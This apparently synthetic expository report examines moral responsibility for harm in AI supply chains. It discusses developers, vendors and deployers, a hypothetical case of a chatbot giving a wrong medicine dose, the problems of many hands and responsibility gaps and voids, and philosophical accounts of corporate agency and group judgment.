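# Moral responsibility for harm across the AI supply chain

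## The firms in an AI supply chain and what responsibility means

An AI supply chain consists of the organisations that together make an AI service and offer it to the public. One firm trains a model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. Another sells access to the model, and a third builds it into a product that patients, shoppers or job applicants use. If the product harms someone, moral responsibility concerns which of these firms deserve blame and how much, which is a separate question from who must pay for the harm.

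It can be unclear who is responsible for a harm even when the facts are known. Each firm may have made a small mistake, or no obvious mistake, and the harm may have come from how their actions combined. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a group can deserve blame beyond what its members deserve. The same question arises for AI services, where firms deal with each other through contracts and may not even know of one another. Blame depends on what each firm did, knew and could have changed, so this report first explains how the supply chain works.

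### From developer to user

The simplest chain has four positions. A developer trains a model and releases it. An API vendor sells other firms access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send a question to the vendor's computers and receive the model's answer. A deployer, which may be a firm or a public body, builds the model into a service. Users type the questions and act on the answers. The developer sometimes sells access itself, and other vendors may sell it too. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell the models of Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

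Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) gave an early account of this structure in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. They objected that most people writing about accountability for algorithms still pictured a single organisation that built a system and answered for it. By then, several firms were jointly producing each result, with data flowing between them. Universities, for instance, bought exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's face recognition. In such an arrangement, the vendor keeps the model on infrastructure it owns or manages and charges for each call, so the customer deploys a model without ever possessing it.

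Cen, Gailmard and colleagues have since tried to chart the whole supply chain in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). They started from 36 major suppliers of models, searched month by month for news articles, press releases and company blogs, and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026. The map covers about 9,700 organisations. They call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies something the other's AI work depends on, and they call the recipient downstream.

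Some paths through the map follow the four-position chain exactly. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business. But many firms hold several positions at once (OpenAI does research, supplies models and runs a chatbot), and user data flows back upstream to improve the models, so Cen and colleagues prefer the word "network" to "chain". The links also change. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues wrote that customers could reach OpenAI's commercial services only through Microsoft's cloud, but the newer map also includes Google's cloud as an outlet. The map relies on public documents and is densest around the large model suppliers, so it is probably thinnest among small deployers such as clinics, where a patient would get hurt.

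Each party controls different parts of the finished service. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call these parts components and describe how they accumulate. The developer sets the model's basic behaviour and limits. Firms further down the chain add safety filters, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) and their own documents for the model to consult. The user adds preferences and a history of earlier messages. The model itself may have two makers, because some deployers fine-tune it (train it further on specialised material). *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as joint work in which the upstream firm supplies the base model and computing power, and the downstream firm supplies data and expertise in its field.

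Knowledge is divided among the parties in a similar way. According to Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how people will use them. Deployers are often smaller and have less technical expertise, yet they adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about faults found further up the supply chain. (Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model, while the European Union's AI Act uses it for an organisation that puts an AI system to use. A clinic that builds and runs its own chatbot fits both definitions.) Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a party can see of the supply chain. A firm knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those firms deal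 with, but little beyond that.

A risk that arises upstream can stay hidden from the people downstream for several reasons. Reed and colleagues suggest that a firm sometimes keeps what it knows to itself, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. Sometimes the firm does not realise that it has created a risk. Other risks arise only when parts from different firms are combined, so nobody encounters them until the service is running. Neumann and Singh imagine such a case. An employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, a language model writes a crisis response, and the employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report. Testing the language model alone would probably have revealed no fault.

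### What passes between the firms

Firms further down the chain pay those above them for access to the model. The developer's documentation of how it tested the model and what went wrong should come with that access, but when a vendor stands between the developer and the deployer, the documentation may not reach the deployer.

Firms in the supply chain pass rules to one another by contract. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, allow a school and its users to use the service only in compliance with Anthropic's usage policy, so the policy applies to people who never dealt with Anthropic. Smaller customers generally get a standard take-it-or-leave-it contract. As Cobbe and colleagues read such contracts, vendors reserve the right to change or withdraw the service at will and disclaim legal responsibility for what happens through its use. A contract can also contain an indemnity, a promise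 by one firm to cover another's losses from a certain kind of claim. Clauses like these settle which of the signing firms bears a cost, but they are weak evidence of who deserves blame, because a strong firm can push a cost on to a weak one for reasons unrelated to fault.

A vendor keeps some power after the sale, since it can monitor traffic for misuse and cut a customer off. But Cobbe and colleagues found that vendors made few checks, if any, on who their customers were or what they intended. The researchers also thought that monitoring would let a vendor see only one or two steps of the chain.

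The deployer has much less influence over the vendor. A vendor with many customers doesn't depend much on any one of them, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of the parties in AI supply chains, notes that an application built around one model's peculiarities can be costly to move to another. A deployer may therefore be free to choose a safer supplier when it signs a contract but have largely lost that freedom a year later. Still, Cobbe and colleagues concluded that typically no one party has overall control of a chain, however influential some of them are.

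### Four senses of "responsible"

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter on AI and blame, distinguishes different senses of "responsible" using the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison through a laboratory. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks, and several colleagues die. She is causally responsible because she played a part in the events that led to the deaths, though few people would condemn her. If she instead belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be morally responsible, and disapproval or punishment would be in order. In both cases she also has a role responsibility, the duty that comes with her job to check the tubes for cracks and see that the room is properly sealed.

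*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which draws on a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, adds legal liability, meaning exposure to legal punishment or to a legal duty to pay compensation. Liability and blame often go together, but either can exist without the other. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect even if it wasn't careless, and a firm can behave badly without breaking any law.

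Porter and colleagues also divide moral responsibility into attributability and accountability. An event is attributable to someone who brings it about voluntarily and knowingly, and it is reasonable to ask that person for their reasons. An accountable person has also failed to show the care or respect they owed to others, and so deserves resentment, punishment or a demand for an apology. Disputes over harm from AI services are usually about accountability, because people want to know who deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes blame as a response that may follow once someone judges that a person is morally responsible for wrong or bad behaviour, but people often deserve blame that nobody expresses.

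Role responsibility is a duty to ensure that something does or does not happen, and a firm can have such a duty long before any harm occurs. Blame and liability concern harm that has already occurred. Neglect of a duty is the most familiar ground for blame, but Porter and colleagues insist that having had a duty does not by itself make anyone blameworthy when things go wrong. They worry in particular about clinicians, whom hospitals may treat as the final safeguard after many decisions by designers and managers. A clinician who follows a mistaken AI recommendation may take all the blame for a failure that began elsewhere. Porter and colleagues would first ask whether the duty was fair to assign, meaning that it was clearly stated, suited to the setting, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties.

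### The conditions of blame

Accounts of blame usually require agency, a causal contribution, knowledge, control and wrongdoing, though writers group these differently.

An agent is something that can act for reasons and could have chosen otherwise. Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems because, in their view, these systems cannot choose not to act as they do. They accept institutions as agents, but only in the weak sense that an institution's agency reduces to that of its human members. Both positions have critics.

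Lawyers often test whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the act. This test fails when two acts would each have been enough to cause the harm. If two fires meet and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither counts as a cause under the test. Porter and colleagues prefer the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under NESS, an act is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without the act. Both fires pass this test. However, NESS does not rank causes by importance.

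The knowledge condition for responsibility is harder to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* lists four things a person plausibly has to be aware of when acting: the action, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives to it. Porter and colleagues require that the party was not acting in ignorance and that it could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. A laxer standard would keep only the second requirement. The gap between actual awareness and reasonable foresight is large in a supply chain, where ignorance is normal and sometimes convenient. A firm that never opened its supplier's documentation seems to have an excuse if blame requires actual awareness, but it may have none if blame requires only reasonable foresight. Defenders of the awareness standard can reply by tracing the blame back to the firm's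 earlier decision not to read the documentation, but that works only if the firm was aware, when it made the decision, of what it was neglecting.

A party has control if it could, in practice, have acted differently. Van de Poel and Sand note that many philosophers assume nobody can be responsible for what is beyond their control, but add that the kind of control required may depend on the kind of responsibility at stake. A firm might have enough control over a product to be obliged to improve it, but too little over one conversation to deserve blame for what happened there.

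Under the wrongdoing condition, people who cause harm without doing anything wrong are not to blame. A surgeon who operated carefully on a willing patient who then died was an agent, contributed to the death, knew the risk and could have declined to operate. But if operating was a reasonable choice, the surgeon deserves no blame. Some of these conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Porter and colleagues accept that a person may be partly at fault for an accident.

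### The dosage case

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a general-purpose language model. The developer's tests show that the model sometimes gives wrong doses of medicines in long conversations, and it reports this in the model's documentation. An API vendor sells access to the model with a warning filter that flags doubtful answers for a person to check. The vendor ships the filter switched off and does not tell its customers about the developer's finding. A clinic buys access from the vendor and builds a chatbot for its patients, but it has dropped the nurse who would have read the warnings. In a long conversation, the chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, and the patient takes it and is harmed. Nobody at the three firms intended or foresaw this harm.

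The filter can only flag an answer, not block it, so a nurse has to act on the flag. A nurse would have seen a warning only if the filter had been on and a nurse had been at work to read the screen. Neumann and Singh warn about protective measures like this, which can fail because they depend on several parties.

The vendor can therefore truthfully say that switching on the filter alone would not have saved the patient, and the clinic can say the same about keeping the nurse. Neither lapse caused the harm on the "but for" test, but both did on the NESS test, because either lapse, combined with the wrong answer, was enough to leave the patient without a warning. It is harder to say whether the vendor's silence about the developer's finding was a cause. If the clinic had heard about the long conversations, it might have kept the nurse and asked for the filter, or it might have carried on as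 before.

No firm knew all the relevant facts. The developer knew of the fault in general and had documented it, but did not know about this clinic. The vendor had the developer's documentation and chose the filter's default setting, but did not know that the clinic had no nurse. The clinic knew that nobody was reading warnings, but no one had told it that the model had trouble with doses.

The example deliberately leaves open whether the developer could have fixed the fault before release at a bearable cost, whether the clinic could have found the documentation itself or switched the filter on, and why the clinic cut the nurse's post. A clinic that cut the post to pay for another doctor would have left the patient as unprotected as one that cut it to raise profits, but the two may not have fallen equally short of the care they owed.

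## Why blame can be hard to place

Three firms fell short before the patient in the dosage case took the wrong dose, and none is the obvious culprit. Philosophers use three terms for such difficulties: the problem of many hands, the responsibility gap and the responsibility void. These difficulties have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another, though writers often conflate them.

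The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. He argued that so many officials contribute to government policy in so many ways that it is hard "even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the result (quoted in Braham and van Hees, *Voids or Fragmentation*, 2018). In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of when nobody answers for AI, locates the problem both inside firms, where teams and managers share responsibility, and between firms that supply one another. In all these settings there are people who could bear blame, but it is hard to work out which of them should, and how much.

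Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns, its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does, so blaming them would be unfair. This responsibility gap would exist even if only one person had built the machine. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, says such a gap exists when the machine's autonomy leaves nobody, including the machine itself, responsible for what it did.

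A responsibility void occurs when several parties together produce an outcome but none of them meets a stated definition of responsibility for it. This can happen without any machine involved, and even when everyone knows who did what. Changing the definition may remove the void. The philosopher Philip Pettit has used voids inside groups to argue that the group itself must sometimes be responsible.

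Any of the three can produce a responsibility shortfall, in which the contributors can fairly bear less blame than the harm seems to call for.

### How engineers pass responsibility along

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) provides some of the best evidence of how the problem of many hands looks to people who build AI systems. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 of them: employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals, along with university researchers and open-source contributors. They recruited participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals, and most interviews lasted about an hour.

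Engineers usually build software in modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work. This lets many people work on one large system. Widder and Nafus found that working this way also shaped what engineers felt responsible for. Participants in their study readily agreed that AI systems could do harm, but tended to think that preventing it was the job of someone else, almost always elsewhere in the supply chain.

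A researcher who had devised a general method for improving models could think of no worrying uses for it except the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another participant compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipes. He said that if a customer turned the pipes into gun barrels, he did not know how he could stop it, because he had not made the gun.

One engineer, who was building machine translation demonstrations from an open-source framework and existing models, passed responsibility both up and down the supply chain. He did not take full responsibility for the framework because it came from an open-source project, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias, so he did not look for it in the translations. He thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

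Responsibility was also unclear to people working closer to the users. A technical lead at a company that built virtual-reality services for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work. He also worried about his supplier, since his product ran on a Facebook platform he did not trust.

The participants had reasons for passing questions on. A student building software to detect cancer did not know how the X-ray machine had produced his images. Others said nobody had given them time for ethics work, or they lacked the authority to answer for the wider business. Some teams gave the ethics paperwork to contractors.

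But some participants had more influence than this suggests. One company cancelled a contract after press reports that the customer was using its software unethically. Another team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection (whether something is a face) into facial recognition (whose face it is). A determined customer could still have trained its own model, but the team made misuse harder. This weakens the excuse that a supplier without full control bears no responsibility.

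The interviews record how some engineers thought and cannot show how common these attitudes are. They also took place before ChatGPT was released, when far fewer firms bought access to language models. An earlier study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found a similar pattern. Its respondents wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility with users, although one who worked on healthcare AI felt directly responsible for some users' well-being.

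The parties in the dosage case may have had the same habits. The developer published its finding, perhaps expecting the vendor to pass it on. The vendor supplied a filter, perhaps expecting customers to switch it on if they needed it. The clinic may have assumed that a product on sale was safe. Each expectation sounds reasonable on its own, but together they would have left the patient unprotected. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each party can plausibly redirect blame to another.

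### Whether learning machines add a problem of their own

The engineers could at least point to other people. Matthias's worry was that sometimes there is nobody to point to. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, replies that this is an older problem in a new setting. The argument, which Llorca Albareda had also set out in a 2024 summary, goes roughly as follows:

1. The gap arises because nobody has the control over the AI system that responsibility requires.
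2. What follows depends on what kind of agent the system is. It may be a moral agent that can bear responsibility, a moral agent that cannot, or no moral agent at all.
3. If it can bear responsibility, the way to understand it is as part of a responsible collective agent, and the problem becomes one of collective agency.
4. If it cannot, whether or not it is a moral agent, only people are left to bear responsibility, and the problem becomes one of many hands.
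5. So the gap is always one of these two problems.

Llorca Albareda accepts that AI has some distinctive features. It gives people new things to be responsible for, such as huge databases and the criteria used in training, and a great many AI systems are in use.

Blame may be hard to place even when only one person contributed to the harm. Königs describes an engineer who designs, programs and operates an autonomous vehicle alone, which sets aside the problem of dividing responsibility among many people. In the original version, she makes no effort to reduce the risks, the vehicle injures bystanders, and she is clearly to blame. It is less clear that she would be to blame if she had taken every reasonable precaution and the vehicle had still caused harm in a way nobody could have predicted. If she is blameless in that case, the number of contributors cannot be the reason, because she worked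 alone.

A defender of the reduction could answer that real systems always have many makers, if only because so many people produced the training data. That is probably true of any large language model on sale today, but it is a fact about how the industry happens to work and does not show that the two problems are the same.

The defender could also say that the careful engineer had an ordinary accident, which leaves no gap to explain. Königs makes a similar challenge. If autonomy excused even careless or malicious people, a commander who sent out an autonomous weapon without considering the risk to civilians would be blameless, which is very hard to believe. If autonomy excuses only people who took due care, it is unclear what autonomy adds, since careful people who cause harm with ordinary machines are often blameless too. People who believe in the gap therefore need an example of conduct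 that would deserve blame with a conventional machine but not with an autonomous one. Königs does not rule out such an example, but doubts that gaps would matter much even if they occurred.

I find no easy candidate among AI services.

 Releasing a system whose behaviour nobody can predict may itself be careless, and in that case the blame returns to whoever released it.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. On Llorca Albareda's reading, Tigard treats responsibility as a richer and more flexible practice than the gap argument assumes. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces too much responsibility. On this account, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. A careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck still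 owes the parents an explanation, though he can escape blame by showing that he took care. Likewise, the engineers, testers and users who contributed to an AI accident all have to answer for it. Kiener's account establishes who owes an explanation, but it leaves open who deserves blame.

### Outcomes for which nobody qualifies

Voids depend on definitions, so a small example is the easiest way to see how they arise. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use clemency for prisoners on death row. In many American states, a clemency board and the governor must both support a petition, or the execution goes ahead. Suppose that the prisoner is innocent. Jiang and Naumov hold a party responsible for a bad outcome only if it had an action that would have guaranteed a better one, whatever the others did. (They call the absence of any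 such party a gap, but it is a void in the sense defined above.)

| Board | Governor | Prisoner | Responsible if they choose independently | Responsible if the board chooses first | Responsible at second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| supports | grants | lives | – | – | – |
| supports | refuses | dies | nobody | governor | – |
| refuses | grants | dies | nobody | nobody | board |
| refuses | refuses | dies | nobody | nobody | board |

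If the board and the governor choose independently, neither can guarantee that the prisoner lives, because the other may refuse. If the board chooses first and the governor knows its choice, a governor who refuses a petition the board supported is responsible for the prisoner's death, since granting it would have saved the prisoner. But if the board refuses, neither is responsible, because the board could not be sure the governor would grant the petition and the governor could not overrule the board.

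The last column applies an idea from *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025). A party is responsible at second order if it could have guaranteed that no void would arise. By supporting the petition, the board would have ensured either that the prisoner lived or that the governor was responsible for the death. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference where nobody reviews a submission. The assigned reviewer is normally responsible, but if the chair never assigned one, the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the missing review. They prove that if each of *n* parties acts once, in a fixed order and knowing the earlier choices, someone is always responsible at order *n* or lower.

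Second-order responsibility gives a strange account of the board's fault. The board's refusal was enough to ensure an innocent person's death, so the natural complaint is about the death, and only secondarily about having no one to blame for it. This suggests that the guarantee test is too strict.

The definition in Braham and van Hees is less demanding. A party is responsible if it can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, its conduct was a cause on the NESS test, and it had a reasonable alternative less likely to contribute to the outcome. If the board and the governor both refuse, each refusal is a cause, and each could instead have given support, which could not have contributed to the execution. Both are therefore responsible, so there is no responsibility void.

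Some responsibility voids remain even under this definition. Braham and van Hees imagine two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and the friends miss each other because they choose different ones. Neither could have made a choice that was less likely to fail, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting.

In the clemency case, support always helps the prisoner, but in the meeting case, going to the station helps only if the other friend goes there too. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, prove that this kind of difference matters for committees that vote on several criteria and base the decision on the majority view of each. If meeting a criterion always pushes the decision in the same direction, no void can arise, provided that members may vote against their real opinions. Voids become possible when the effect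 of one criterion depends on another. For example, a farm policy that increases food production is attractive if the country needs more food and wasteful if it does not.

Removing voids has a drawback that Braham and van Hees call fragmentation, in which different parties become responsible for different features of the outcome. Their main theorem is that when no single party can force every outcome, a procedure can exclude voids only if it allows fragmentation. Supply chains typically have no party with that much power, so one should expect fragmentation in them. In the dosage case, the developer might be responsible for the wrong answer, and the vendor and the clinic for the missing warning.

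Jiang and Naumov also worry about the opposite of a void, which they call diffusion. If fish die only when two factories both pollute a river, either factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible and each can blame the other. Having the parties act in a known order can remove a void but not existing diffusion. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking a large procedure for either defect is computationally hard, even when each party acts only once.

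### Which problem the dosage case shows

The case of the filter and the nurse has the same structure as the clemency case, since a warning needed both. If those were the only choices, neither firm could have guaranteed the warning, so neither would be responsible under the guarantee test. But if the vendor chose first and the clinic knew its choice, the vendor would have second-order responsibility.

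But the firms had choices besides the filter and the nurse. The clinic could have guaranteed that its chatbot harmed nobody by not launching it, and the developer could perhaps have fixed the fault before release. Whether there is a responsibility void therefore depends on which alternatives we can reasonably expect of a firm. Under Braham and van Hees's definition, there is no void even if the filter and the nurse were the only choices, because each firm had a safer option and each firm's lapse was a cause of the harm.

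That definition assumes that the parties know the relevant facts, but each of the three firms knew only some of them. If blame requires actual awareness of the danger, each firm may have an excuse, which would again leave a responsibility void. The excuses are much weaker if blame requires only reasonable foresight, because a vendor that has a report of wrong doses can foresee that some customer will run a medical chatbot.

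A responsibility gap is the least convincing explanation. Nobody could have predicted the particular answer, but the developer's tests had found that kind of error, and the vendor had the report. The model's autonomy does not excuse a failure to warn of a known fault. A gap would be more plausible if the tests had found nothing, the filter had been on, and an attentive nurse had seen no warning because the filter missed the error.

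The dosage case is mainly a problem of many hands, though an unusually simple one, because what each of the three firms did is already known. Deciding how much blame each firm deserves would be much harder than identifying the firms involved.

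## When an organisation counts as an agent

Anyone who blames the vendor for shipping the filter switched off treats a company as something that decides and acts. But "the vendor" may only be shorthand for the people inside the company. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that when people say the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws, they mean that all or most industrial workers are. On that view, blaming the vendor can only mean blaming some of its staff.

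Quinton's reading has difficulty explaining some ordinary groups. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives an example from Margaret Gilbert. A company appoints the same people to two committees, one on office dress and one on its new phone system. All the members think spandex trousers are unsuitable for the office, and they all know that the others agree. Yet the dress committee may hold that spandex is unsuitable while the phone committee has no view on the matter. Something besides the members' opinions must therefore determine what a committee thinks, and the obvious candidate is the way it is organised.

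### French's internal decision structure

Peter French argued from 1979 onwards that corporations are moral persons, basing his argument on what he called the corporate internal decision structure. One part of this structure is an organisation chart, which sets out who holds which post and whose approval a decision needs. The other part is a set of rules, mostly found in a firm's procedures and policies, for recognising a decision as the firm's own. Suppose the developer's release committee votes to release a model, following the required procedures and for a reason that fits company policy. On French's account, the developer has decided to release the model, even if one member voted to get a bonus and another to please the chair. If an engineer instead uploads the model on a whim, the developer has not decided to release it, even though the model is just as public.

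French also distinguished aggregates from conglomerates, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains. A crowd at a road accident is an aggregate, and any blame it deserves divides among the people in it. A university or a large company is a conglomerate. It has procedures for making decisions and admitting members, so it stays the same group as people come and go. French held that such a group can deserve blame as a whole. Critics replied that organisation is a matter of degree, and clubs and small charities do seem to fall in between.

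A bigger difficulty is that French quickly concluded that having intentions makes a firm a moral person. Many animals act on intentions, but few people think they deserve blame. A firm's decision structure may show that it acts, but to deserve blame it must also be able to tell good conduct from bad.

### The release committee

Christian List and Philip Pettit define agency without mentioning people or groups, then ask whether a group can meet the definition. According to *Group Responsibility* (List 2019), an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on the second in light of the first. A thermostat just about meets this definition. A firm also meets it, because it has forecasts and targets and acts on them.

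An agent must also keep its judgments reasonably consistent. If a firm records both that a model is unsafe and that it is fit for sale, staff cannot act on those judgments and customers cannot rely on them. Consistency is hard for a group to achieve, even when every member is consistent.

Suppose that the developer in the dosage case has a release committee of three. They all agree that they must hold the release if the flaw is serious and the safeguards cannot be relied on, and otherwise need not. They vote as follows:

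| | The flaw is serious | The safeguards cannot be relied on | We must hold the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | yes | yes | yes |
| Product manager | yes | no | no |
| Lawyer | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A group's majority judgments can be inconsistent even when each member's judgments are consistent. A majority may accept each premise of an argument while a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already found it in courts with several judges. For example, a majority may find that a contract was valid and a majority may find that the defendant's conduct breached it, while only one judge finds the defendant liable.

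If the committee votes only on the conclusion, it releases the model. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it withholds the model against the wishes of two of its three members. The conflict between premises and conclusion is easy to miss when the votes are months apart. A committee might decide in March that the flaw is serious and in June that the safeguards are unreliable, then vote in September to release the model without anyone checking the earlier minutes.

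### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting on every question is only one procedure, and a cleverer one might avoid the inconsistency. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always avoid it while meeting three conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
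- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

Judgments are rational here if they are complete, consistent and deductively closed. They are complete if, for each proposition on the agenda, they include either it or its negation. They are consistent if they never include both, and deductively closed if they include everything on the agenda that follows from them. The theorem is that no procedure meeting the three conditions always gives the group rational judgments. It applies to any group of at least two people whose agenda includes two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. For the committee, "we must hold the release" amounts to the claim that both premises are true.

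The committee's votes show why. "The flaw is serious", "the safeguards cannot be relied on" and "we need not hold the release" each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the committee must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept that it must hold the release, which implies the first two statements it rejected.

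The same reasoning covers a larger committee with an odd number of members. If the extra members come in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, each pair gives each of the three statements one more supporter and one more opponent. A committee with an even number of members can split evenly on whether to hold the release.

Real committees therefore have to give up at least one condition. Members can try to bring their views closer together, which gives up universal domain. According to List and Pettit, their views are close enough if the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose judgments are consistent. The release committee cannot form such a line. It could instead let its chair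 decide, which gives up anonymity, or vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, which gives up systematicity.

Another solution is to require a larger majority and accept that some questions will go unanswered. With *k* questions, requiring support from more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members guarantees consistency. The release committee has three questions, so it would need more than two-thirds, which means all three members. Nothing in the table has that much support, so the committee would have no view on a model due for release.

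List and Pettit conclude that a group's view is not a simple function of its members' views. When a committee uses its members' views on the flaw and the safeguards as premises for deciding whether to hold the release, its decision may differ from the one most members favour. Pettit thinks this makes the group an agent distinct from its members, although everything it thinks and does still comes from them.

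The 2002 theorem alone does not quite establish this. The committee could accept each statement in the table only if all three members accept it, and otherwise reject it. That rule counts everyone equally and makes the group's view on each question a function of its members' views on that question. It never produces inconsistent judgments, because everyone accepts the conclusion exactly when everyone accepts both premises. But it gives up systematicity, since accepting "we must hold the release" takes three votes and accepting the opposite takes one. A developer would be rash to adopt this rule, because a single optimist could get a model released, but the 2002 theorem does not exclude it. Later theorems do exclude such rules, though only for propositions that are more tightly connected than these.

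### Explaining a firm from outside

In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, Deborah Tollefsen (2002) argued that certain groups are literally agents with intentions, and that social scientists have good reason to explain events by those intentions. Her argument rests on interpretationism, the theory that something is an agent if and only if others can interpret its conduct in terms of beliefs and aims. This test relies on how a group behaves, so an observer can apply it without seeing the minutes of the group's meetings. An observer might explain the vendor's default setting by supposing that the vendor wanted few complaints about false warnings and believed that careful customers would switch the filter on. If the same beliefs and aims also predict what the vendor does when a large customer complains, that counts in favour of treating it as an agent.

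List offers a similar argument. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by treating it as an agent that pursues profit based on its beliefs about its markets. If such explanations require attributing beliefs and aims to the firm, there is at least a provisional reason to think the firm really has them. The reason is only provisional because false theories sometimes explain things well, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

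Tollefsen's test is useful to a patient or journalist who will never see the developer's records. However, it may count too many things as agents, since people can also explain a thermostat's behaviour by what it "wants". *Interpreting Organizations* therefore requires an agent to have a rational point of view, and argues that organisations have one. An agent deliberates from this point of view, which carries authority and responsibility. An observer then needs some sign that the firm weighs reasons, which makes the test more like List and Pettit's. Strohmaier (2020) contrasts interpretivist theories with functionalist ones, on which a group has a belief if something within it plays the role that a belief plays in a person.

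Tollefsen also appeals to how people feel about groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), she denies that anger at a company is misplaced or really directed at its employees. People do resent companies, but they could be mistaken to do so. Whether a company is a fit target for resentment depends on what it can do.

### Fitness for blame

Pettit gives three conditions for what he calls fitness to be held responsible. The agent must face a choice between better and worse options. It must be able to judge which option is better, which requires understanding and access to the evidence. And it must have enough control to act on that judgment. Pettit compares these conditions with the catechism test for a serious sin: grave matter, full knowledge and full consent. An agent that meets Pettit's three conditions is a candidate for blame, but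 whether it is to blame depends on what it did.

A firm that counts as an agent can easily meet the choice condition, since any firm that acts for long will face choices that matter morally. It can also meet the judgment condition, because its members can put a moral question on the agenda and decide it by the procedure they use for other questions. A firm's constitution might keep such questions off the agenda, and members would then have to change the rules first. Pettit thinks few groups would restrict themselves this way, and asks why society should let anyone set up a firm that cannot evaluate its own choices.

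Control is harder to establish, because everything a firm does is done by some person. In the thirteenth century Pope Innocent IV held that a corporate body could not be excommunicated, and Aquinas defended this by arguing that only individuals act. If the employee who sets the filter's default controls that setting, the vendor may seem to have no control left.

Pettit answers with the example of a closed flask of boiling water. One molecule strikes the glass hard enough to crack it, but because the water was boiling, it was almost certain that some molecule would, so the temperature also helps to explain the break. Similarly, a firm controls an action if its procedures ensure that someone will perform it, with another person ready to step in if the first one fails. The employee controls whether he or she is the one to do it. One can test whether the firm had control by asking what would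 have happened if that employee had refused. If the vendor's product policy would have led a colleague to choose the same default, the vendor was in control. If the default was one programmer's mistake, which no procedure required or checked, the vendor did not control it in this sense, though it may still have been at fault for having no check.

### When the members have excuses

Pettit uses these conditions to argue that a firm can be responsible when its members are not. The argument can be set out as follows:

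1. A firm can meet the three conditions for a harmful act.
2. Its members can all have full or partial excuses for their own parts in that act.
3. So a firm can be fully responsible for a harm when none of its members is.

Pettit adds a practical reason for blaming firms. If only individuals could bear blame, people could set up a company to do something harmful and arrange matters so that each of them had an excuse. That would be a good reason for a practice of blaming firms, but it does not show that firms deserve the blame.

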